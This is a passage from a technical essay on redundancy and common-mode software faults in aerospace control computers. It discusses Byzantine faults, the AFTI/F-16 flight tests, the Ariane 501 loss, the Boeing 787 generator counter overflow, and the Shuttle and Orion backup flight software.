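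Driscoll adds that designers have too little experience to judge what is unlikely. He estimates that an engineer halfway through a career has spent less than 5,000 hours hands-on with real systems, while the requirements concern failures that should occur less than once in 10 million to 1 billion hours. In one of his cases, a bus transmitter kept sending a clean, regular signal after its controller had switched it off, because overheating had turned its amplifier into an oscillator. In another, a capacitor exploded in one of three redundant trays that shared an enclosure in a military system, and fragments went through the other two and disabled them. The second case is a common-mode failure rather than a Byzantine one, but the designers probably would have dismissed both as too unlikely.

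In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003), Driscoll, Hall and colleagues also describe a series of incidents in the control system of a fly-by-wire airliner that almost led to all aircraft of that type being grounded.

In an experiment with TTP/C, a data bus for cars and aircraft, random damage caused Byzantine faults. Each computer on the bus has a controller chip that sends its messages in assigned time slots. Researchers bombarded one chip with heavy ions, which sometimes made it transmit slightly too early or too late. When a message came slightly early, chips with fast clocks accepted it and those with slow clocks rejected it. The protocol required all chips to agree on which messages were valid, so the two groups stopped communicating with each other.

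To handle this, TTP/C required chips in the smaller group to stop transmitting, which worked if the fault was brief. But if the faulty chip was in the larger group, or was programmed to rejoin after a failure, it could keep dividing the others until the whole system failed. The makers added error checks to later versions of the chip.

In both the TTP/C tests and STS-124, the mechanism for excluding bad units caused most of the damage. Driscoll calls such mechanisms inherently dangerous and thinks it safer for a unit to shut itself down. One way to do that is to build each unit from two processors that compare their results and stop if the results differ.

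### Computers that drift apart in time

Healthy computers can also receive different inputs when nothing is broken, because they read their sensors at different moments. The Shuttle's designers avoided this by synchronizing the computers hundreds of times a second. Some aircraft designers let the computers run unsynchronized. Regenie, Chacon and Lock (1986), in *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems*, list the arguments for this. Each computer depends less on the others, the system needs less hardware, and it should resist lightning and battle damage better. The disadvantage is that even nominally identical clocks drift, so the time difference between the computers, called skew, can take any value. Their outputs never match exactly, so each computer must tolerate some difference before it declares another one failed.

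The experimental AFTI/F-16 fighter flew with three identical unsynchronized computers in a year of tests that ended in July 1983. Each computer and its associated equipment formed a channel. The designers wanted three channels to do the work of four and keep the aircraft fully controllable after any two failures. If the whole digital system failed, the aircraft was supposed to switch to a simple analog backup.

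On flight 44, each of the three channels declared the other two failed, although no hardware had failed. Mackall (1988) explains the sequence in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*. The pilot was holding full rudder pedal at about 170 knots, the speed below which the software faded out pedal commands in certain control modes. Because of sensor noise and skew, the channels' airspeed readings differed by 3 knots, so each channel let through a different amount of the pedal command. Each then used its own amount as the starting value for an integrator, a calculation that adds up a signal over time. The channels' commands to the canards, small control surfaces near the front of the aircraft, diverged until all three channels registered failures.

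The analog backup should have taken over, but the designers had considered two simultaneous failures impossible, and the software did not allow for them. The pilot could not reset the system but landed safely with one channel in control. Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall (1984) add in *Design Implications From AFTI/F-16 Flight Test* that the pilot had no reliable information about the system's state, because one channel was transmitting to the displays while a different one was receiving.

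Single channels had registered similar false failures on flights 23 and 28. The test team knew that skew might cause several channels to fail together and had accepted the risk. Over the test programme, comparing the computers with one another caused far more trouble than the hardware did. Mackall counts 15 false failures that came from the design, against one real hardware failure in flight, a bad pin in the wiring. The computers failed less than a fifth as often as predicted.

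Another false failure came from a software switch that chose between two calculations in the roll controls. When one channel flipped the switch and the others did not, the channels ran different control laws. The programmers changed the software so that the channels voted on the switch position. The new version passed its tests, but the same failure occurred on the next attempt in flight. The software took the vote correctly, but each channel kept using its own switch position instead of the result. Testing missed the mistake because skew was random and the simulation left out sensor noise.

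Mackall concluded that testers could not try every possible time difference between the computers. He recommended that designers avoid unsynchronized channels and give every channel the same sensor values. His advice is consistent with the condition for exact voting that Lala and Harper set out six years later.

Computers can still disagree when they choose the middle value instead of requiring an exact match. NASA describes how this can happen when several computers each choose the middle of the same three inputs. To survive a second failure, many designs also block any input that is too far from the last value chosen and replace it with zero. Suppose the limit is 10 units, and the inputs are 9.5, −9.5 and a third that wavers around 0. One computer reads the third input as +1 and blocks −9.5 because it is more than 10 away. Another reads the third input a moment later as −1 and blocks 9.5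 instead. If blocked inputs stay blocked and the third input then falls to −9, the first computer chooses from 9.5, 0 and −9 and outputs 0, while the second chooses from 0, −9.5 and −9 and outputs −9. They continue to disagree even though both have followed their instructions.

Lamport and colleagues proved that requiring only approximate agreement does not reduce the number of units needed. If three generals could always agree on an attack time to within 10 minutes despite one traitor, they could use one time to mean "attack" and a much later one to mean "retreat", which would solve the original problem.

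### What agreement guarantees

The two conditions in the generals' problem concern whether the lieutenants act together, not whether the order is a good one. If a traitorous commander orders everyone to attack when the army should retreat, the procedure succeeds and the whole army attacks. Lala and Harper make the same distinction for computer inputs, calling an input congruent if every channel has the same value and valid if that value is correct. An agreement protocol provides only congruence. If a blocked air-speed probe reports 100 knots to every computer while the aircraft is flying at 200, the protocol ensures that they all use 100. Correcting the error requires comparing readings from several probes.

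The computers must still agree on their inputs, because otherwise healthy ones can vote one another out. But this agreement also means that every copy of a program receives the same input at the same point in its calculation, including any input that triggers a fault in the program.

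## One software fault in every copy: Ariane 501 and the Boeing 787 generators

A fault that every copy of a program shares can produce a wrong answer that the voter passes on, or it can stop all the copies and leave the voter with nothing to compare. If the copies stop, an identical standby computer does not help, because whatever stopped the first computer has already stopped the standby or soon will. In a review across its programmes, NASA (2026) listed common-cause software defects among the dominant categories of hazard.

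*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an outage at NATS, which runs air traffic control in Britain. Recent changes had exposed an old fault in the software of its main flight server. When an operation triggered the fault, the server shut itself down, as designed. The standby server ran identical software and shut down too. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

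### The loss of Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight, numbered 501. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, it veered off its flight path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer that measures the rocket's orientation and movement.

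The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, and both ran throughout the flight. The main computer used data from the active unit and would switch to the backup if the active one failed and the backup was still working.

Each unit calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On flight 501 the value was too large. The conversion caused an error that the program did not handle, and the unit shut down.

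The backup unit failed first, 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later. Each unit had its own sensors, so they probably reached the limit at slightly different moments. If each unit failed at random once every 10,000 hours on average, the rate used in the STS-9 calculation, the chance of the second failing within 0.05 seconds of the first would be about 1 in 720 million.

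The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, which had stopped in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. As the active unit shut down, it put a diagnostic pattern on the data bus, and the main computer treated it as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters began to tear away, and the self-destruct system fired.

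The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The faulty conversion belonged to a function that aligned the unit before launch and produced nothing meaningful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the project kept it, apparently because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

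The overflow therefore did not corrupt any number that the rocket needed in flight. If the program had ignored the error, the flight would probably have continued.

### A design that guarded only against random faults

The board put much of the blame on the response to the error. The specification required a unit to report any software exception (an error that interrupts normal processing), save a record of it and stop the processor. The unit could not then restart in flight because it could no longer work out the rocket's orientation.

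Shutting down a unit makes sense after a random hardware failure, since the other unit is probably healthy. The board criticized a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. On flight 501, that approach led two units with working hardware to shut down. The Shuttle's designers had avoided automatic shutdown partly because a shared software fault could turn off every computer. Driscoll advises that a unit that may be faulty should shut itself down to protect the healthy ones, but this carries the same risk when the units share the fault.

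During development, engineers found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those three within range. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against any trajectory, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. A third identical unit would have had the same three unprotected variables.

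Testing could have exposed the fault. In ground simulations of the whole flight, the project replaced the real inertial units with software models, partly because it considered the units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the flight's actual trajectory data and reproduced the failure.

The board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct. It also recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best estimate. The second measure would probably have saved flight 501, but it makes hardware failures harder to handle. A unit with a broken gyroscope would keep sending bad data, and with only two units the main computer could not tell from a disagreement which one to trust.

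Ariane 4's record offered little reassurance because Ariane 5 flew differently, but a good record under similar conditions can also mislead. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 that landed at Taipei in June 2020. Its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, and it lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic braking. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known failure of this kind.

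### The Boeing 787 and the 248-day counter

A fault can also affect every copy without any unusual input. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described a fault that Boeing had found in laboratory tests of its 787 airliner in a directive published in the Federal Register (2015). The aircraft has six generator control units (GCUs), and the four main ones manage the generators on its engines. A software counter inside each GCU overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the GCU into failsafe mode.

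Failsafe mode is a reasonable response when one GCU fails, since the other generators keep running. But if all four main GCUs had been powered up at the same time, their counters would overflow together. The aircraft would lose all alternating-current power in any phase of flight, and the pilots could lose control. The FAA considered the danger urgent enough to issue the directive without waiting for public comment.

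The directive does not give the counter's size or speed, but the figure of 248 days suggests both. A signed 32-bit integer can count up to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the counter advances every hundredth of a second, it runs out after

2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds, and 21,474,836 ÷ 86,400 = 248.55 days.

One step after reaching its largest value, the counter in the usual arithmetic jumps to its most negative value. An unsigned 32-bit counter advancing 200 times a second would overflow after the same time, so the calculation does not prove which design Boeing's supplier used.

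The FAA required airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, which reset the counters. Even an aircraft that missed one of these shutdowns would have been powered for only 240 days by the next. The work took about an hour and cost $85 per aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this rule and gave airlines 12 months to install corrected software in all six GCUs. Once they had done so, they could stop the regular shutdowns.

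### Why staggered restarts help

The 787 risked losing all four main generators at once because every GCU had the same fault and their counters all started at the same time. Restarting the units at different times, a practice called staggered restart, removes the second condition. If technicians started the four main GCUs one day apart, the first would stop after 248 days and the others would follow at one-day intervals. The aircraft would lose one generator at a time while the other three kept working, and technicians would have a day to restart each stopped GCU before the next one reached its limit. The fault would still be in all four units, but its effect would resemble an isolated hardware failure.

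The gap between restarts must be longer than the time needed to notice a failure and restart the unit. If a GCU can restart only on the ground, the gap must exceed the longest flight. The FAA instead required airlines to reset every counter early, which prevented the failure as long as they kept to the schedule. It could do so only because Boeing had discovered the limit, whereas staggered restarts would also limit the damage from a counter that nobody knew about.

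Staggered start times work only when the trigger depends on how long a unit has been running, such as an overflowing counter, a memory that slowly fills up or a rounding error that grows. They would not have prevented the Ariane 501 failure, in which both units failed because of the rocket's velocity. Staggering also conflicts with exact voting, which requires every replica to be in the same internal state. If a counter affects the outputs, replicas that started on different days may disagree even when all are healthy. The 787's generator control units (GCUs) could have started at different times because they don't have to match each other bit for bit.

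Restarting after a failure can help when the trigger has already passed. Ashmore and colleagues describe a front-line military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed through the speed of sound. The aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to coast through the interruption, and the pilot did not notice. Engineers discovered the failure only because a weapons test recorded unusually detailed data. A restart would help little if the condition persisted, such as when the software failed whenever the aircraft flew upside down.

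### NASA's survey of 55 software incidents

In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, examined 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023. About 90% involved spacecraft, aircraft, launch vehicles or missiles, and the rest came from medicine and commerce. She separated software that did the wrong thing from software that went silent, meaning that it stopped or lagged badly, and judged whether a reboot would have fixed each problem.

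| What the software did | Incidents | Curable by a reboot |
|---|---|---|
| Gave wrong or unexpected output | 47 | 1 |
| Went silent | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 4 |

A reboot would have fixed three of the silent failures: the Shuttle computers' failure to synchronize before the first launch in 1981, the North American power failure of 2003 and the worldwide Facebook outage of 2021. It would also have fixed one case of wrong output, in 1991, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an incoming missile and 28 soldiers died. A rounding error in the battery's software had grown the longer the system ran, so restarting would have cleared it.

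A watchdog timer can detect software that goes silent, but wrong output is harder to detect. Prokop's survey classifies Ariane 501 as wrong output, although both inertial units had shut down, because the main computer acted on the diagnostic pattern. Prokop judged that a reboot would not have saved the rocket.

The 7% that a reboot would have cured is probably too low for software failures in general. Prokop's teams collected incidents that caused deaths, losses, delays or serious close calls and for which they found credible references, so a computer that crashed and recovered after a quick reboot would seldom have been included. The categories also depend on judgement. On STS-124, a cracked diode made the Shuttle's computers disagree, but this counts as a software incident with wrong output because better software could have handled the bad data.

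Prokop says that many of the incidents, perhaps all, could count as common-cause failures, but she includes systems with only one computer, where any software error affects the whole system. She does not say how many incidents affected several redundant computers at once or whether a backup would have helped in each case, so her survey gives no failure rate for voting systems.

Prokop judged that additional code could have prevented 22 of the 55 incidents. The program usually lacked instructions for a situation its designers had not anticipated, as in the 2008 Qantas flight on which spikes in sensor data made an Airbus pitch down. No incident came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system. She concludes that a backup should have its own requirements and tests, and that these matter more than a different type of computer or language. A second team working from the same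 incomplete requirements would probably leave out the same code.

In a technical bulletin, NASA recommends that a backup program be simpler than the primary one, and says it can cover as little as a few critical functions. NASA's software handbook adds that a dissimilar backup needs physical separation. It gives the example of redundant equipment of different designs that all draws power through one conduit, so a single cut disables everything.

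A backup also needs a way to take over at the right time. A switch that activates only when the primary software goes silent would not have worked in most of Prokop's 47 cases of wrong output, because the software was still running. She recommends a separate monitor that detects wrong behaviour, or a crew or ground team that can override the software. Ariane 501 broke up less than three seconds after the first unit failed, which left little time for either.

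## The Shuttle's separately written backup software

The Shuttle's fifth general-purpose computer (GPC) ran a backup program called the backup flight system (BFS). The four voting GPCs ran the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS).

### Why the fifth computer got different software

In NASA's first design, the fifth GPC only managed equipment that the crew could do without. Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, recounts that a panel reviewing the plans for the first glide tests called flying without a backup an unnecessary risk. The panel was concerned about the complicated scheme that kept the other four computers in step and about the lack of direct manual control. Apollo crews could fall back on an analog control system or bypass the electronics and fire the thrusters directly, but Shuttle crews had neither option.

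In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981), Garman, who was deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, dates the decision to write the backup software to 1976. He explains that the four voting computers protected against hardware failures, but a serious fault in the primary software (PASS) could stop all four at once, and the orbiter could not fly without them.

Testing could not rule out such a fault. By the first orbital flight, the PASS had more than 400,000 words of code. Humphrey and Price, in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, estimate that trying every combination of its branches would have taken more than 10,000 years on the fastest computers of the time. They say NASA chose to have a partly isolated team write a smaller backup program after considering two other options. One was to add more internal checks to the PASS, but its designers were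 already using every practical one. The other was to have a completely isolated team write a second full version, but this would have cost too much and duplicated functions that a backup did not need. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* adds that the backup was not allowed to make the PASS less reliable or add much to the crew's training.

According to Garman, the two programs shared their requirements, their programming language (HAL/S), the compiler and the model of computer. IBM in Houston wrote the PASS, while Rockwell in California was responsible for the BFS. Each had its own operating system. The PASS scheduled work using IBM's system of interruptible tasks, while the BFS used the fixed time slots that Rockwell had argued for.

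Jenkins, in *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle*, writes instead that the BFS had its own requirements. Both accounts may be right. Humphrey and Price write that the BFS developers reviewed all the PASS requirements to see which applied to the backup, so the two sets were probably separate documents with much the same content. A mistake in the PASS requirements could therefore have reached both programs.

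The organizations that worked on the two programs also overlapped. Rockwell wrote the BFS operating system and displays, but the Draper Laboratory programmed its guidance, navigation and control, and Intermetrics programmed most of the rest. Draper engineers had suggested how the PASS computers could stay synchronized, and Intermetrics had written the compiler. By 1993, Intermetrics was also the contractor that independently checked both programs, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993).

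To save money, the BFS team reused data from the PASS tests. In one test the two programs agreed closely but were both wrong. Chevers says the error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but it showed the danger of relying on comparison alone. The team then checked more cases independently.

The BFS also became more complex. The version for the glide tests had about 12,000 words of code, half of them for flight control, and the team tested it in hundreds of simulated flights. At first it only had to hold the vehicle steady long enough for the crew to bail out. For orbital missions it also needed guidance and navigation, and it grew to almost 100,000 words. It still fit into one GPC's memory, whereas the PASS had to be loaded in parts for each phase of flight.

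### How the backup followed the flight

The *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook* explains that the BFS could not send commands over the flight-critical buses until the crew engaged it. Until then, it monitored the PASS computers' requests for sensor readings, received the same replies, and did its own calculations. Garman notes that it depended on the PASS only to fetch this data.

A failing PASS could still send the BFS bad data, a problem the engineers called pollution. To try to prevent it, they had the PASS send the BFS only a few essential values, and the BFS sent nothing back. Each PASS computer sent its own copy of these values. The BFS voted on the copies and then checked that the result was reasonable, since all the copies could share an error. The PASS was also supposed to request data at particular times, and if the BFS detected an unexpected request on a bus, it ignored all data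 on that bus.

Either pilot could engage the BFS by pressing a button on a hand controller. The switch gave control to either the four PASS computers or the fifth GPC, never to both. Once engaged, the BFS first collected data from the steering equipment so that its commands would not cause sudden movements. It also checked whether the PASS had properly completed critical sequences, such as booster separation, and if not, it repeated the whole sequence.

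Once the PASS stopped requesting data, the BFS received no new readings and could only extrapolate from earlier ones. It stayed ready for only a short time, so the crew had to decide quickly whether to switch to it, and Garman says that astronauts trained to do so. Andrew Klausman, technical manager for the BFS, says in SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* that in some parts of a flight, 120 milliseconds without control could have destroyed the vehicle. No pilot could notice a failure and press a button in that time, so the BFS could not have protected against every sudden failure of the PASS.

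Garman also writes that the crew could not switch back from the BFS to the PASS. If the crew was in doubt, the normal advice was to stay with the PASS. Engaging the BFS also ended voting among the computers, because the BFS ran on only one. If that computer had an error, it restarted its work at the beginning of the next major cycle, and it kept restarting if the error persisted.

### The cancelled launch of 10 April 1981

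About 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first planned launch, the backup software (BFS) failed to synchronize with the primary software (PASS), and NASA cancelled the attempt. The PASS had run for almost 30 hours without trouble, so engineers suspected the BFS. Garman traces the cause to a timing fault that had been in the PASS for about two years.

The four PASS computers' clocks differed slightly, so the computers took the time from a queue of upcoming tasks. The next task's start time was always slightly in the future, but it was the same in every computer. When the first GPC started up, this queue was supposed to be empty, so the program would use the clock instead. The GPC then chose a start time for its regular tasks that would line them up with the telemetry system, which sent data to the ground.

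About two years before the launch, programmers placed a shared routine for setting up the data buses ahead of this calculation. The routine included a short delay, which put an entry in the queue, so the GPC took the time from that entry instead of from the clock. This was harmless at first, but about a year later programmers lengthened the delay slightly to solve an unrelated problem. From then on, the GPC had a 1 in 67 chance at each start-up of choosing a start time and then treating it as already past.

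This happened when technicians turned on the first GPC, 30 hours before the planned launch. If a regular task's start time had already passed, the operating system postponed the task by one cycle, which Jenkins puts at 40 milliseconds. Nearly all the regular tasks in the PASS therefore ran one cycle late, and the other GPCs adopted the same timing. A few tasks did not depend on the calculation, including one that collected commands Mission Control had sent to the orbiter. That task ran on time, so it was one cycle early relative to the delayed tasks.

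When the BFS started, it took its timing from the PASS's cycle counter. It then detected these requests a cycle before it expected them, on two of the four groups of buses that carried most of the flight-control equipment, so it ignored all data from both groups and could not synchronize. Voting among the PASS computers had not revealed the fault, because all four were late by the same amount.

By early afternoon, experts had worked out most of this from the computers' memory contents. Switching the GPCs off and on that night cleared the fault, and the Shuttle launched on 12 April. An IBM analyst found the last part of the explanation about eight hours after the launch. NASA had been willing to fly without the full explanation because a set of computers that started with the right timing kept it.

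Tests were unlikely to reveal the fault. It had a 1 in 67 chance of occurring at each start-up, so engineers would have needed about 46 fresh starts for an even chance of seeing it once, and most simulations skipped the full start-up to save time. The engineers would also have needed an accurate model of the telemetry system or a test that included both programs. Garman says the fault apparently did occur in a laboratory about four months before the flight. He says engineers who saw such a fault would be tempted to try again, would fail to repeat it, and could blame the laboratory equipment.

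### Whether the backup made the Shuttle more reliable

The BFS had detected a real fault that the four voting computers had missed for 30 hours. According to Chevers, however, later analysis showed that the mission could have flown successfully with the fault, and that the BFS would have corrected its timing if the crew had engaged it.

Supporting the BFS had also helped to create the problem. IBM had to make the PASS's requests for data more predictable so that the BFS could follow the PASS, and it did so late in a difficult development. Programmers tied most regular tasks to the cycle counter but left out a few, including the one that ran early on launch day. Garman considered the mismatch between the two ways of scheduling one of the root causes of the delay.

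Garman accepted that the BFS had reduced the risk from a software fault shared by the PASS computers. But he reported that people in the project still disagreed about whether the Shuttle was more reliable overall than it would have been if the PASS had matured alone. The BFS made the system more complex, and people may have relied on it too much. Still, almost everyone who worked on the PASS felt more comfortable having the BFS there.

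The disagreement comes down to three quantities. Let p be the probability that the PASS fails during a critical phase, r the probability that the crew then engages the BFS in time and it works, and q the extra risk of losing the vehicle that the BFS introduces. The backup removes a risk of pr and adds q, so it helps only if

pr > q.

If p were 1 in 1,000 and r were one half, the added risk would have to be below 1 in 2,000. NASA could not measure any of these quantities from a few flights. If having the BFS made the PASS developers less careful, it also raised p.

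NASA had planned to remove the BFS after the first few orbital flights. According to Humphrey and Price, it stayed because engineers were still finding errors in the PASS, in proportion to the number of changes they made to it, and they expected many more changes. Even when there were few changes, the number of new errors fell gradually instead of dropping to zero.

### The simulator session that locked up all four computers

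On 30 September 1981, the crew of the second Shuttle flight was in a simulator, practising an emergency landing in Spain after all three main engines had failed. All four PASS computers then locked up, and large Xs covered the displays they controlled. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that the crew engaged the BFS after 10 seconds.

Orr, who had tested the PASS for years, traces the failure to a module that rearranged the flow of propellant to the steering thrusters. The module needed several passes and used a number to track its next step. In the simulation, the third engine failed so soon after the second that the module restarted partway through without resetting this number. The number no longer matched any step, so the program jumped into unrelated code. The jump corrupted the part of memory that controlled how the processor handled errors,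 and the operating system began logging the same error every 345 microseconds and did nothing else.

All four computers made the same jump, but the BFS was unaffected. The same fault had been in the PASS on the Shuttle's first flight, but it could take effect only if the program detected the third engine failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second.

Jack Clemons, who managed the development and verification of the flight software at IBM, described the response in an interview with Gifford and Spector (*The Space Shuttle Primary Control System*, 1984). His team had seen milder errors of this kind in other modules that needed several passes. Three recent recruits wrote seven questions for finding them, and a trial group of programmers using the questions found every known example but also raised some false alarms. The whole organization then checked its code and found 17 real errors.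 The only serious one could have removed safety checks on the solid rocket boosters during launch, and IBM corrected it before the second flight.

If this lock-up had happened in flight, only the BFS could have restored control, but it might not have been able to land the orbiter. The later *Shuttle Crew Operations Manual* says that the BFS did not support contingency aborts, the emergency procedures for flights that lose more than one engine. One reason was that it could not control the orbiter's roll with a single engine running.

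### The errors that could have lost a crew

Orr lists seven PASS errors that he says put crews at risk, including the one that caused the lock-up. One of the seven, the booster command error, was present only during a launch attempt that NASA stopped on the pad.

| PASS error | What would have triggered it | Orr's estimate of the odds | Would the BFS have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted module locks up all PASS computers | Third engine fails about a second after the second | Less than 1 in 240 | Yes, in the simulator |
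| Delay between "arm" and "fire" commands for separating the boosters | Two modules run in the same cycle | 1 in 6 | Only within four seconds |
| Steering thrusters fire without propellant | Another engine fails within 1.5 seconds of the start of certain emergency fuel transfers | Less than 1 in 240 | No |
| Invalid entry overwrites vital system data | Crew types a wrong number during ascent or entry | About 1 in 1,000, probably lower | Yes |
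| Ascent and entry control programs run together | Engines stop early, within a certain speed range | About 1 in 10,000 | Yes, if the orbiter was still recoverable |
| PASS computers stop while changing buses | Certain hardware failures as the crew reassigns the buses | 1 in 18 if those failures occur | Yes |
| Program misses an engine failure at lift-off | Engine fails within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition | About 1 in 100,000 | Only if the crew noticed in time |

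The odds in the table are not comparable, because 1 in 18 applies only if an unusual set of hardware failures has already occurred, while 1 in 240 is an upper limit based on the risk of engine failures. The loss of several engines triggered two of the errors that Orr thinks the BFS could have handled, so the manual's warning about contingency aborts also applies to them.

The thruster error shows that a second program cannot undo everything the first has done. The PASS would have left the thrusters without a path to their propellant and then fired them, so they would have been out of use by the time the BFS took over.

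In the case in the last row, the PASS would have kept running and steered slightly wrongly, and the crew might not have noticed until it was too late for the BFS to recover. Most of the incidents in Prokop's survey were of this kind.

Orr lists eight more errors that NASA corrected before flight. He judges that the BFS would have taken over successfully in three cases, and in two more if the crew had noticed the problem, but could not have recovered the vehicle in another two. One of the last two errors, found in October 1982, was a limit set to 1.61 instead of 0.05. The PASS expected the limit in g, but someone had supplied it in feet per second squared, and 0.05 g is 1.61 feet per second squared.

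In the eighth case, from March 1983, the PASS would have worked correctly but the BFS would have failed. A change to the PASS made it send four guidance values to the BFS in the wrong order. If the crew had engaged the BFS during launch, it would have steered incorrectly. The PASS team had not checked the change with the BFS before releasing it, and the error appeared as soon as engineers ran the two together to prepare for crew training.

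Engineers found all of Orr's most serious errors through ground tests or by reading the code. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, they spent more than two years looking for remaining faults and found five of the seven errors in the table. Orr records no flown error of this severity discovered after flights resumed in 1988. But he adds that the PASS still contained more than 300 errors of all kinds in 1986. Jenkins reports a post-*Challenger* analysis that put the rate at 0.11 errors per 1,000 lines of code, or about 46 errors in a program of 420,000 lines. The two counts may define an error differently, but they suggest that engineers can underestimate how many faults remain in heavily tested software.

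Orr's analysis contributed to NASA's decision to include PASS errors in its risk estimates. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study, used 30 years of experience to estimate the risks of the early flights in hindsight. For the first flight, it estimated a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would destroy the orbiter during launch and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew. By STS-133 in 2011, the estimated chance of a catastrophic software error during launch was 1 in 4,400. The total estimated risk of losing the crew and vehicle fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90 over the same period, so software made up about 2% of it both times. The software estimates don't measure how much of the improvement came from the BFS.

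### No engagement in flight

Shuttle crews apparently never engaged the BFS in flight. Chevers wrote that it had never had to demonstrate its capability, and that NASA had dropped a planned test in orbit because the schedule was full and confidence in the system was high. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), citing the Shuttle's flight log, reports that no crew had used the backup by then. Orr's list, published after the programme ended, contains no severe PASS errors discovered during the later flights.

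Jenkins says that NASA's experimental F-8 aircraft used the BFS software during practice landing approaches on eight flights in March and April 1977. For the Shuttle itself, the evidence that the BFS would have worked comes from simulations. The team had based most of its early test cases on PASS tests, which assumed fairly normal flight. Since a crew would engage the BFS only after a massive failure, the team added about 100 abnormal situations and combined them into 37 test runs. All but a few succeeded, and Chevers attributes the exceptions to mistakes in the test procedures or misunderstandings of their purpose.

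### Orion's backup software

NASA used the same idea in Orion, the capsule for its Artemis missions to the Moon. Orion's four main flight computers run identical software on identical hardware. NASA's *Orion Backup Flight Software* (2023) explains that one problem could disable all four, so engineers made the backup as different as possible. Hirsh and Gupta (2023), in *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)*, call it "even more dissimilar" from the main system than the Shuttle's backup was.

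| | Shuttle backup | Orion backup |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Same model as the primary | Different hardware |
| Compiler | Same | Different |
| Operating system | Different | Different |
| Programmers | Different company, with some overlap | Different team |
| Takeover | Crew presses a button | Automatic |
| Return to the primary software | Not possible | Once the primary has recovered |

The backup is also much smaller. NASA's *Avionics and Software* gives the main flight computers more than 750,000 lines of code, while Hirsh and Gupta put the hand-written part of the backup at fewer than 40,000. The backup automates less and leaves more decisions to people. During launch, engine burns and reentry, when the primary software cannot restart quickly enough, the backup runs constantly and can take over at once. In other phases, its main job is to keep the crew safe for about three hours while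 the primary software recovers.

The Shuttle's designers had rejected automatic takeover, but Orion's backup takes over automatically. It sends commands all the time, and a selector ignores them while at least one main computer is sending its own. If all four main computers stop sending, the backup's commands go through without crew action. This removes the delay that limited the Shuttle's BFS. Each main computer compares its own internal results and stops sending if they differ, then resets and rejoins the others within 22 seconds.

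As Hirsh and Gupta describe it, the selector responds when the main computers go silent. If a software fault made all four send the same wrong command, they would still be transmitting, so the backup would not take over automatically. The crew can take manual control, but, as on the Shuttle, they would first have to notice the problem.

Orion's backup ran and sent commands during reentry on Artemis I, the uncrewed 2022 mission, but all four main computers were working and it never took control. Hirsh and Gupta warn that programmers can forget the backup when they change the primary software. Such a change caused the Shuttle's 1983 error, in which the BFS received guidance values in the wrong order.

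## How airliners combine voting with dissimilar computers

The Shuttle and Orion kept their separately written software in reserve, but fly-by-wire airliners use their dissimilar computers on every flight. In the Airbus A320, two kinds of flight control computer share the work, and each computer has two channels that check each other. The Boeing 777 has three flight computers that vote. Each contains three different processors, and all nine run the same program.

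### The one-in-a-billion requirement

Similar American and European regulations require both manufacturers to show that any combination of failures with catastrophic consequences is "extremely improbable". Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that in practice this means a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Regardless of probability, no single failure of the flight controls may be catastrophic, even in combination with another failure that has gone unnoticed.

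The figure of 10⁻⁹ covers physical faults, such as a broken component. Engineers assess design faults only qualitatively, according to *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001). Regulators guard against design faults by requiring a strict development process, with separate guidelines for systems, software and electronic hardware. Traverse and colleagues found no clear requirement that an aircraft survive a design fault, unless the manufacturer wants to do less to prevent such faults during development. A software fault shared by every computer therefore adds nothing to the calculated probability, although it could easily be the largest part of the real one.

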